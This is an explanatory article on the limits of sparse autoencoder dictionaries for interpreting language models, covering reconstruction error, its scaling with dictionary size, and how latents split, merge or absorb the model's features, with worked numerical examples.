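# The limits of sparse autoencoder dictionaries and the side effects of ablating their features

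## What a sparse autoencoder is and what its dictionary is meant to explain

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each vector of that activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Many entries have a recognisable theme, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge, so researchers use them to explain what a model computes on a given text, and to edit the model by switching an entry off or turning it up. However, a dictionary leaves out part of the activity, and its entries may divide the model's information differently from the way the model does. Removing one entry can also make the model less fluent or worse at tasks unrelated to the entry's theme.

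### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model holds at one layer for one token. Most language models are transformers, whose layers share a running activation vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it.

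A single number in an activation rarely means much on its own. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a tiny transformer that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each property the model represents, called a feature, has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) pairs this with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles.

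Two features can share one dimension if they rarely occur together. For example, positive numbers could stand for French text and negative numbers for recipes. Few texts are both, so a readout that keeps only the positive part usually recovers the first feature, and one that keeps only the negative part usually recovers the second. The method fails for a French recipe because the two values cancel. This interference results from sharing a dimension, and it decreases as the features become rarer. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the one-dimensional case, a nonlinear readout of this kind approaches perfect recovery of both features as they become sparse, while the best linear readout still leaves half the variance of each unexplained.

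Neither hypothesis is settled. Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron with mixed responses does not prove superposition, since rotating perfectly orthogonal feature directions also produces such neurons. The linear view has known exceptions as well. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites circular representations in the Mistral and Llama models that need more than one dimension each, and an argument that the evidence supports linearity only for some features.

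Much of the literature also calls the entries of an SAE's dictionary "features", which assumes that they correspond to the model's own features. That question should stay open, so "latent" is the neutral word for a dictionary entry. Each latent has a fixed direction and an activation value on each token.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE works in two steps. Given an activation x, the encoder computes one value for every latent:

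f = σ(E(x − b) + c)

The decoder then adds up the latents' directions, each multiplied by its value:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

E is a matrix with one row per latent, b and c are learned offsets, and the function σ sets most of the values to zero. The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of x that the sum doesn't capture. The dictionary has many more latents than the layer has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues fitted up to 131,072 latents to a layer of 512 neurons.

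Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise a loss of the form

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, S charges for active latents, and λ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and sparsity. No term in this basic loss refers to what the language model goes on to do with the activation. An SAE learns to imitate vectors, and any connection between its latents and the model's behaviour is something researchers have to check afterwards.

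A two-dimensional example illustrates the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. The activation is x = (3.3, 4.1), the offset b is zero, and only one latent is active, with unit direction (0.6, 0.8) and value 5. The latent contributes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). This leaves an error of (0.3, 0.1), whose squared length is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10.

The multiple of that direction closest to x is 0.6 × 3.3 + 0.8 × 4.1 = 5.26, which would reduce the squared error to about 0.03. But if S adds λ to the loss for each unit of value, the loss is smallest at 5.26 − λ/2, so a penalty with λ = 0.52 shrinks the latent to exactly 5. The remaining 0.03 is at right angles to the latent's direction, so only another latent can remove it. One with direction (0.8, −0.6) and value 0.18 would remove it completely, but it would add 0.52 × 0.18, about 0.09, to the penalty, so it stays inactive. Part of the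 error in this example therefore comes from underestimating an active latent, and part from omitting a direction that would increase the penalty more than it reduced the error.

### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU

The first SAEs for language models used the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone, with an L1 penalty, the sum of all the values, as in the example. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains why this penalty works poorly with ReLU. Before ReLU is applied, a latent's value tends to be high when its feature is present and low, but not always negative, when the feature is absent. ReLU keeps the small positive values, which are false positives. Training can push them below zero by lowering the latent's offset, but that lowers every genuine value by the same amount. Training can also reduce the L1 penalty by shrinking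 the values and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. To prevent this, designers either fix the directions at unit length or, as Templeton and colleagues do, multiply each value by the length of its direction before computing the penalty.

TopK drops the penalty and trains on squared error alone, keeping the k largest values on each token and setting the others to zero. With k = 1, the latent in the example would take its full value of 5.26. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, preferred TopK partly because it lets the experimenter set the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. However, TopK gives a trivial token as many latents as a difficult one. The variant in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this by picking the largest values across a batch of tokens, so that tokens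 average k active latents each.

JumpReLU gives every latent its own threshold θ. Values below θ become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, so deciding whether a latent is active is separate from estimating how strongly. The penalty is the number of active latents. Because this count changes in steps, it has no useful slope for training to follow, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues substitute an artificial slope in a narrow window around each threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with open weights, their SAEs reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, and human and automated raters found randomly chosen latents of the two kinds about equally interpretable. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats BatchTopK and JumpReLU as joint state of the art. The two are closely related, since a BatchTopK SAE becomes a JumpReLU SAE with one shared threshold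 after training.

### Measuring a dictionary

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained is the total squared reconstruction error over many tokens, divided by the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a dictionary that does no better than always outputting the mean. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance, so the unexplained fraction was at most 0.35.

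This measure treats all directions alike, although the model may depend heavily on some and hardly at all on others. Researchers therefore also replace the original activation with the reconstruction in the running model and see how well the model still predicts text. They usually measure this with cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is in nats when it uses natural logarithms. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A loss of 2.5 nats gives a perplexity of e^2.5, or about 12.2, and a loss of 2.8 nats gives about 16.4. This seemingly small rise of 0.3 nats multiplies perplexity by about 1.35, whatever the starting loss.

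A common measure of reconstruction quality compares the increase in loss from using the SAE's reconstruction with the increase from setting the whole activation to zero. The main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% of the loss by this measure, and their largest recovered 94.5%. Gao and colleagues distrust the measure for the residual stream, because zeroing it damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. Their largest SAE scored 98.2% when inserted into OpenAI's GPT-4, yet it raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

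### How latents get their labels

Training does not label the latents. The simplest way to label one is to collect the texts on which its value is highest and look for what they share. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also describes comparing the latent's direction with the output vector for each word in the model's vocabulary, then listing the words that the latent makes more likely.

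Dictionaries with millions of entries need automated labelling. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 passages on which a latent was active and asked it to describe the latent. A language model then used only that description to predict the latent's values on other passages, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. Among the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, a label about the letter W scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than having no label. On average, their latents scored higher than neurons or the directions found by older statistical methods, but this advantage had nearly disappeared by the final layer.

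A latent may look coherent in the passages that activate it most strongly but respond to unrelated things at lower values, so Bricken and colleagues sampled passages from the whole range of values. One of them rated the samples without knowing which came from latents and which from neurons. He gave the median neuron 0, meaning that he could not even form a hypothesis, and the median sample from a latent 12, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

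A label can also be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues recall a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" scored highly. The remedy is to look for counterexamples. The 2026 version of *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a latent in Claude that responds to the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python. The latent was also active for the same misspelling in C and Scheme but not in an English sentence, so the label "typo" would have been too broad. It also responded to division by zero, so "typo in code" would have been wrong too. The researchers concluded that it responds to a broad range of errors in code.

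Such checks mostly establish specificity, which means that the concept is present when the latent is active. It is harder to measure sensitivity, which is whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present, and the same researchers say they had more difficulty with it. A latent labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" may be labelled accurately and still not activate on some mentions of the bridge.

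### From a one-layer model to public suites

The method caught on in the autumn of 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues applied it to the residual streams of two small research models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, applied it to a one-layer transformer. It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model until May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues published dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The larger dictionaries wasted more of their latents, and about 65% of those in the largest were dead, meaning that they were never active over ten million tokens. A month later Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, reported a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 in which only 7% were dead.

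Open suites then let people use SAEs without training their own. Gemma Scope covers Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama Scope covers Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Engels and colleagues used 329 SAEs from the two suites in a single study.

### Three claims behind the use of a dictionary

Explaining or editing a model through an SAE relies on three claims, stated or implied. One is that the dictionary is complete, meaning that the active latents account for everything that matters in the activation. Bricken and colleagues did not claim this even for their one-layer model, where they expected a long tail of undiscovered features.

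Another reading is that the latents are the model's own variables. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models really consist of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", but they have some evidence for the stronger reading. When they trained a second transformer from a different random start, its dictionary contained an Arabic-script latent whose values correlated at 0.91 with those of the Arabic-script latent from the first transformer. But both transformers had learned from the same data, and Shi and colleagues add that a network need not use a feature just because someone can describe it well.

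The last claim is that editing a latent changes only what its label describes. Editing can mean ablation, clamping or steering. Ablation removes a latent's contribution, usually by setting its value to zero. Clamping fixes the value at a chosen level, which may be negative or far above the usual range. Steering adds a direction to the activation to push the output towards some property. The best-known demonstrations use clamping. When the Golden Gate Bridge latent was clamped at ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping at such a high value shows that the direction has an effect, but it is weak evidence of what happens when the latent is set to zero. Cunningham and colleagues tested ablation on a latent for apostrophes in a Pythia model. The largest effect was the expected one, a lower score for the "s" that often follows an apostrophe, but in all, the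 scores of about 12,000 tokens fell.

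## The part of each activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct

A dictionary is complete only if the reconstruction error contains nothing that the model uses. Running the model on reconstructions tests this, because the reconstructions leave out the error.

### The cost of discarding the error

Gao and colleagues made this substitution at one layer of GPT-4, about five-sixths of the way through the network. It raised the loss to the level that a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have reached. This does not mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. For example, if every tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 10%, and GPT-4 had a loss of 2.00 nats, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss of 2.22 nats. The substitution would then have raised the loss by 0.22 nats. That is still a large increase,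 and it comes from one layer. Explaining the whole network in terms of latents would require reconstructions at many layers, each with its own error.

Gao and colleagues also found that, among TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents, the rise in loss and the squared error are related by a smooth power law as the dictionary grows. A lower squared error in these SAEs is therefore a fairly good sign that the model's predictions will degrade less. This relation can break down if the number of active latents changes after training.

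### The error that a larger dictionary does not remove

The obvious remedy is a larger dictionary. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted their squared error with the formula

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

where n is the number of latents in the dictionary, k is the number active on each token, and L is the fraction of variance unexplained. The first term shrinks as n grows. The second does not contain n at all, so it stays the same however large the dictionary becomes.

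With k = 128, the second term is about 0.177. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the first term is 0.159 and the total error is 0.336. For a dictionary 128 times larger, with 16.8 million latents, the first term is 0.054 and the total is 0.231. The larger dictionary reduces the first term, which depends on width, by two-thirds, but reduces the total error by less than a third. Doubling k, the number of active latents, lowers the second term by only about 6%. The formula holds only while k is small, since reconstruction becomes trivial once there are nearly as many active latents as dimensions.

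Gao and colleagues had not expected a constant. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress. Shi and colleagues point to a control experiment that supports this, in which the error on random Gaussian data scaled as dictionary width to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Doubling the dictionary removes about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on real activations. The error on a mixture of the two would flatten out as the dictionary grows, as the observed error does. Shi and colleagues warn, however, that the constant is an extrapolation beyond the widths anyone has measured. It describes how this method scales, and other methods might leave a different error.

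### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues tested how much of the error is a simple function of the activation. They ran Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens, with SAEs from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope suites. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct, and kept about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and scored them on the rest with R², the share of variance that a regression predicts.

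The two-dimensional example in the previous section shows how part of an error can be linear in the activation. The active latent left out the direction (0.8, −0.6), along which the activation had a component of 0.18. If a dictionary omitted that direction on every token, the missing part would always equal the activation's component along it, which is a linear function of x. The shrinkage of 0.26 in the active latent's value, by contrast, occurs only on tokens where the latent is active, so no linear function reproduces it exactly.

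In the first regression, Engels and colleagues predicted the whole error vector from x. R² ranged from 15% to 72% across the SAEs, and was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with a higher L0. They infer that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the originals. If the regression only undid this shrinkage, the predicted error would point almost exactly along x, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the actual similarity was about 0.5. Shi and colleagues caution that the R² percentages are averages over coordinates. A coordinate that barely varies counts as much as one that varies a lot, so an R² of 72% need not mean that the regression predicts 72% of the error's total variance.

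Their second regression predicted only the squared length of the error, a single number for each token. R² was between 70% and 95%, so a linear probe on the activation can predict fairly accurately how badly an SAE will reconstruct it. The token's identity, the activation's length, the number of active latents and the model's loss were all much worse predictors of the error's length, so the probe's accuracy is not explained by some tokens simply being hard or by long activations producing long errors.

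Adding latents to a dictionary reduces its error, but the tokens it reconstructs poorly mostly stay the same. Engels and colleagues compared pairs of SAEs of different sizes from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They predicted the larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying the smaller SAE's squared error by a single constant. The predictions were good, though less so for SAEs far apart in size.

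### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues use these regressions to divide the error into three parts. The first, the nonlinear error, is the variance that remains unexplained after they add the linear prediction of the error to the SAE's reconstruction. At the middle layers they studied most closely, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew with L0 fixed, but it fell somewhat at other layers.

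They then fit the total error with a power law plus a constant, as Gao and colleagues did for GPT-4. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the fit as

0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

where n is again the number of latents. The part that falls with n is the absent features, meaning features that the dictionary has not learned yet but a larger one would. Many of these are probably rare. The constant of 0.186 lies above the level of the nonlinear error, and the gap between them is linear error that would remain even in a very large dictionary.

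By this fit, a dictionary of 16,384 latents leaves 0.311 of the variance unexplained, and features missing from the dictionary account for 0.125 (40% of the unexplained part). With about a million latents, the unexplained fraction is 0.219, and missing features account for 15% of it. This split depends on extrapolating that the nonlinear error stays flat and that the power law continues.

If the nonlinear error is a separate kind of error, it should behave differently from the linear error. Engels and colleagues tested this in several ways, one of which reused the length regression. When a vector is a sum of nearly orthogonal features, a linear function of the activation should predict the vector's squared length well. The prediction was noticeably worse for the nonlinear error than for the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

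They also trained a new SAE on each part for about 100 million tokens, using a case where the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on linear error left 54%. The labels that Llama 3.1 70B wrote for the latents also scored about five percentage points lower for the SAE trained on nonlinear error. Both gaps are modest, and neither SAE reconstructed its target well.

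The nonlinear part of the error still affects the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction in the running model, the loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part, though the linear part perhaps contributed slightly more than its share.

Engels and colleagues kept a dictionary's decoder directions but replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best combination of those directions on each token. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the network were more useful and predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, so other dictionaries capture some of what one dictionary misses.

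### Are the errors worse than their size suggests?

Researchers have also disagreed about whether SAE errors do more damage than other errors of the same length. In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested this with SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. He replaced each activation with either its reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. He measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The reconstructions shifted the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random changes did. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, and then Daniel Lee and Heimersheim, later found that the gap disappeared when they used a more realistic baseline, which changes the activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations.

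This is probably because real activations differ along directions that later layers respond to, while a random direction in a 768-dimensional space mostly misses them. If so, an SAE's error is about as disruptive as a realistic change of the same size. The replies therefore weaken Gurnee's description of the errors as pathological, but they do not reduce the drop in performance that Gao and colleagues measured in GPT-4, because that measurement did not use a random baseline.

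### How one direction can hide the error

Reported reconstruction scores can greatly overstate how well an SAE reconstructs activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama 3.1 70B. At these layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component, the single direction in which activations vary most. This is caused by massive activations, which are enormous values in a few dimensions at a few positions, often the first token. They serve to draw attention to those positions and reveal little about the text.

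An SAE reconstructs this one direction almost perfectly, because errors along it would be very expensive under a squared-error loss. Suppose that the direction holds 99% of the variance, and the SAE reconstructs it exactly but misses 30% of everything else. The overall unexplained fraction is then 0.30 × 0.01, or 0.3%, and the dictionary appears to be nearly perfect. In general, if w is the share of variance along the dominant direction, the reported fraction understates the error in the rest by a factor of about

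1/(1 − w)

Delisle and Tan found that this approximation held to within 0.2% in the models they measured. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The usual score, based on total variance, therefore understated that error by a factor of about 890. Across the models, their standard SAEs with 64 active latents per token left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

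Not every published figure has this problem. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the suites Engels and colleagues used, the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction was only 1.02 to 1.05 times the overall unexplained fraction. The ratio was 2.1 in Gemma Scope 2, the successor suite, and 98.8 in Qwen Scope, a suite for Qwen models. However, Qwen Scope removed extreme activations before training, and when Delisle and Tan did roughly the same before measuring, its ratio fell to about 1.03. An explained-variance figure therefore means little without a description of how the activations were normalised and filtered.

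The dominant direction also takes up latents. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen 2.5 7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents pointed partly along it. Delisle and Tan therefore remove this component before training and add it back, unchanged, to the reconstruction. The error in the rest of the activation fell by 33.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% for the other models they tested. Inserting reconstructions into the models also did up to 44% less damage. The new method has a small advantage because it uses one number per token in addition to its 64 latents. When they removed one latent to compensate, the method kept 99.4% of the gain on Qwen and between 68% and 80% on three other models. Even so, about 22% of the remaining variance for Qwen is still unexplained.

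A low error also does not prove that a dictionary has found the right directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment on synthetic data with 3,200 known features. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the true features had a close match in its dictionary. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features in the same setting, so they were recoverable, but the BatchTopK SAE's failure to find them did not show in its reconstruction score.

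### Training on the model's predictions

Squared error rewards accuracy where activations vary most, and these need not be the directions that affect the output. End-to-end training tries to correct this. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines it as follows: pass the reconstruction through the remaining layers to get next-token probabilities ŷ, and train the SAE to minimise

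KL(ŷ, y)

where y is what the original model predicts. The loss then depends on what the reconstruction does to the model's predictions.

Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end training for language-model SAEs in 2024. Shi and colleagues describe a case from that work in which the highest-variance direction at one point in the network had no effect on the output beyond the first token when the experimenters swapped in its value from other inputs. An SAE trained on squared error used 593 latents for this direction, while an end-to-end SAE used two.

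A reconstruction can lead to the right predictions through a different internal route, so matching the output is not enough by itself. Training on the KL divergence alone also tends to make the reconstruction less accurate, so Braun and colleagues combined the KL divergence with squared error. End-to-end training also takes more compute. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) gives the example of training six SAEs at a middle layer. Ordinary training runs the language model once, stops at that layer and reuses the saved activations for all six SAEs. End-to-end training needs two forward passes and a backward pass, which together take four times as much compute as one forward pass. It must also run the model to the end, which doubles the compute, and repeat the work for each SAE. Running the language model can therefore take up to 4 × 2 × 6, or 48, times as much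 compute.

Karvonen found a much cheaper way to get most of the benefit. He trained SAEs on squared error as usual and switched to a combined loss only for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run:

½(‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

He reset α on every batch so that the two terms were equal in size. This closed 20% to 50% of the gap between the model's loss with reconstructions and its loss with the original activations. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents per token, but not with 20.

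Other corrections gave similar improvements. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* trains small changes to the language model, rather than the SAE, so that the model performs better when reconstructions replace its activations. Karvonen found that combining this method with his own improved results little more than either did alone. A rank-2 adjustment to the SAE's weights gave more than half the improvement of fine-tuning all of them. He concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share an error that is easy to correct. If so, some of the performance lost by using reconstructions is due to a simple distortion rather than to thousands of missing features.

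A smaller loss gap does not make the latents better units of explanation. On the SAEBench tests, Karvonen's ReLU SAEs improved at representing labelled concepts in single latents and at changing one fact about an entity while preserving others, but became worse at removing a spurious cue from a classifier. The benefit is clearer for researchers who trace a model's computation through latents. They have to include the error as unexplained "error nodes", and a less harmful error leaves less of the computation in those nodes.

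### A dense path beside the dictionary

Some of the error may come from using a sparse dictionary to represent something that is not sparse. Engels and colleagues suggested adding a small dense channel to SAEs for the directions they fail to learn. Deng, Jin and colleagues tested a similar design in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*. They placed a rank-24 linear bottleneck alongside the SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which let up to 24 directions pass through without a sparsity constraint. The number of dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, fell by up to 84%.

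Removing the component that the bottleneck carried in those 24 directions multiplied the model's cross-entropy loss by 7.5. Removing the top 24 principal components, which span almost the same space, multiplied it by only 2.8. Variance therefore doesn't identify the important part. An ordinary dictionary represents the component but spreads it across many latents. When Deng and colleagues ablated the 787 latents most aligned with it, the loss was multiplied by only 2.9. Someone who searched the dictionary one latent at a time could easily underestimate the component.

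Delisle and Tan removed a single direction, while Deng and colleagues allowed a trained group of 24. Both results suggest that sparse latents should not have to reconstruct the whole activation. But these methods improve the dictionary partly by giving it less to reconstruct, and they leave the dense part unlabeled, so someone still has to explain it.

### Evidence of fine-tuning data in the error

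The reconstruction error can contain specific information about the model's training history. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) tests this with membership inference, the task of determining whether a document was in a model's training data, in this case its fine-tuning data. The researchers split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, then trained a separate detector on each.

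In controlled experiments with Pythia models, a detector was worse at identifying which documents had been in the fine-tuning data when it had only the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. A detector trained on the error, the part the SAE did not reconstruct, recovered much of the lost signal. The error gave better detection than the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, which covered six architecture families. The researchers found that the length of the documents, the words in them and the size of the vectors did not explain the result, and the pattern disappeared when they shuffled the documents' labels.

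This is a problem for anyone who ablates latents to make a model forget private or dangerous text, because the ablation changes only the reconstruction. Some edits keep the original error to limit the damage to the model, and they would keep this evidence as well. Discarding the error would remove the evidence, but the model would then have to run on reconstructions alone, which would raise its loss.

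## Model features that the dictionary misses, splits, merges or flattens

A dictionary can reconstruct an activation perfectly and still divide it differently than the model does. Reconstruction depends only on the sum of the active latents, and many sets of latents can add up to the same vector. The latents can therefore fail to match the model's features in several ways, most of which follow from how SAEs are trained.

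### Rare concepts and dictionary size

Some features have no latent at all. *Scaling Monosemanticity* tested whether concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet clearly knows had latents. The researchers gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents with the highest values on the last token. Claude wrote a label for each one, and a human rater judged whether any label singled out the concept.

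Claude can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a latent in the largest dictionary. The test may undercount slightly, since it would miss a borough's latent that ranked sixth.

Whether a concept gets a latent depends largely on how often it appears in text. The researchers repeated the search with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 of each, and estimated how often each word occurred in the SAEs' training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents, some 80 times as many,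 to have an even chance of containing a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

The word counts are imperfect because a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb. The SAEs' training data closely resembled Claude's, so the experiment can't show whether frequency in the SAEs' data or in Claude's matters. If frequency in the SAEs' data matters, someone interested in a rare subject could train a dictionary on text about it instead of building a much larger one.

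A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, a latent for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state would together identify New York City, but there would be no single New York City latent to label or switch off.

### Splitting

Larger dictionaries also split concepts that smaller ones represent with a single latent. The smallest dictionary for Claude had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same effect in their one-layer model, where a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three latents in a larger dictionary.

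Splitting a feature across several latents does little harm if someone finds them all. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". To find such splits automatically, they trained linear probes limited to a few latents, added latents one at a time, and counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it detects), and its maximum is 1. Splits were more common in sparser dictionaries.

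A split can also leave no latent for the general concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, although the model's behaviour may depend on punctuation in general.

### Absorption in a two-feature example

In absorption, the dictionary keeps a latent for the general feature, but that latent fails to fire on some tokens that have the feature. Suppose the token "snake" carries two features, "starts with S" and "snake", with orthogonal unit directions s and n, so that its activation is x = s + n. A dictionary with one latent for each feature reconstructs this as 1·s + 1·n. L0 on this token is 2, and the sum of the latent values, which determines the L1 penalty, is also 2.

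Now change the direction of the "snake" latent to

a = (s + n)/√2

which also has unit length. Since √2·a = s + n, this latent reconstructs the activation exactly on its own, with a value of about 1.41. L0 falls to 1 and the sum of the values to 1.41. The "starts with S" latent has to be silent on "snake", because a second copy of s would give 2s + n, a squared error of 1. It is still active on "sock" and "silver", so its most strongly activating texts all support the label "starts with S".

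The encoder can produce this exception with a single row of weights. If the row for "starts with S" is s − n, the latent's value on "sock", which carries s but not n, is (s − n)·s = 1. On "snake" it is (s − n)·(s + n) = 1 − 1 = 0. The latent's decoder direction is still s, so inspecting only the decoder would not reveal the exception.

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss whenever one feature occurs only together with another. They use a number δ that runs from 0, for the honest code, to 1, for full absorption. The encoder row for "starts with S" becomes s − δn and the decoder direction for "snake" becomes n + δs. Reconstruction is exact for every δ, and the average L1 penalty from the two latents is proportional to

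p₂(2 − δ) + p₁

where p₂ is the probability that both features are present and p₁ is the probability that s is present alone. If these are 5% and 20%, the expression falls from 0.30 to 0.25 as δ goes from 0 to 1.

In the proof, the decoder direction can grow longer than 1, which SAE designers usually prevent. But even at unit length, absorption reduces the sum of the values on "snake". The sum is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1.

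Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on synthetic data with four features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the specific one) occurred only with another (the general one), the SAE learned the absorbing solution. They then varied the strength of the general feature. With both features at full strength, the general latent had a value of 0.22 instead of 1.00, and it fell to zero when the general feature weakened to 0.75. Absorption can therefore be partial, and a low value on the general latent does not mean that its feature is weak.

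### Absorption in a spelling task

A word's first letter is a convenient test in a real model because anyone can check the answer. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few words and their first letters, followed by a word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at that word and picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The latents never matched the probes' average F1. In sparser dictionaries, they tended to have high precision and low recall, so they were usually right when active but missed many words that began with their letter.

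In a dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a "starts with S" latent, with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", a word the model could spell. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. However, its activation was about five times as high, so it contributed roughly as much of the S direction as latent 6510 would have.

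Setting latent 1085, the latent for "short", to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other latent. Ablating it no longer had a significant effect once the S direction had been removed from it. The latent was therefore supplying the information that the word begins with S.

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly although every latent for the letter was inactive. They counted a word as a case of absorption if a single other latent pointed partly along the probe's direction and had by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe correctly assigned to the letter. It was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including those they trained on Qwen2 0.5B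 and Llama 3.2 1B.

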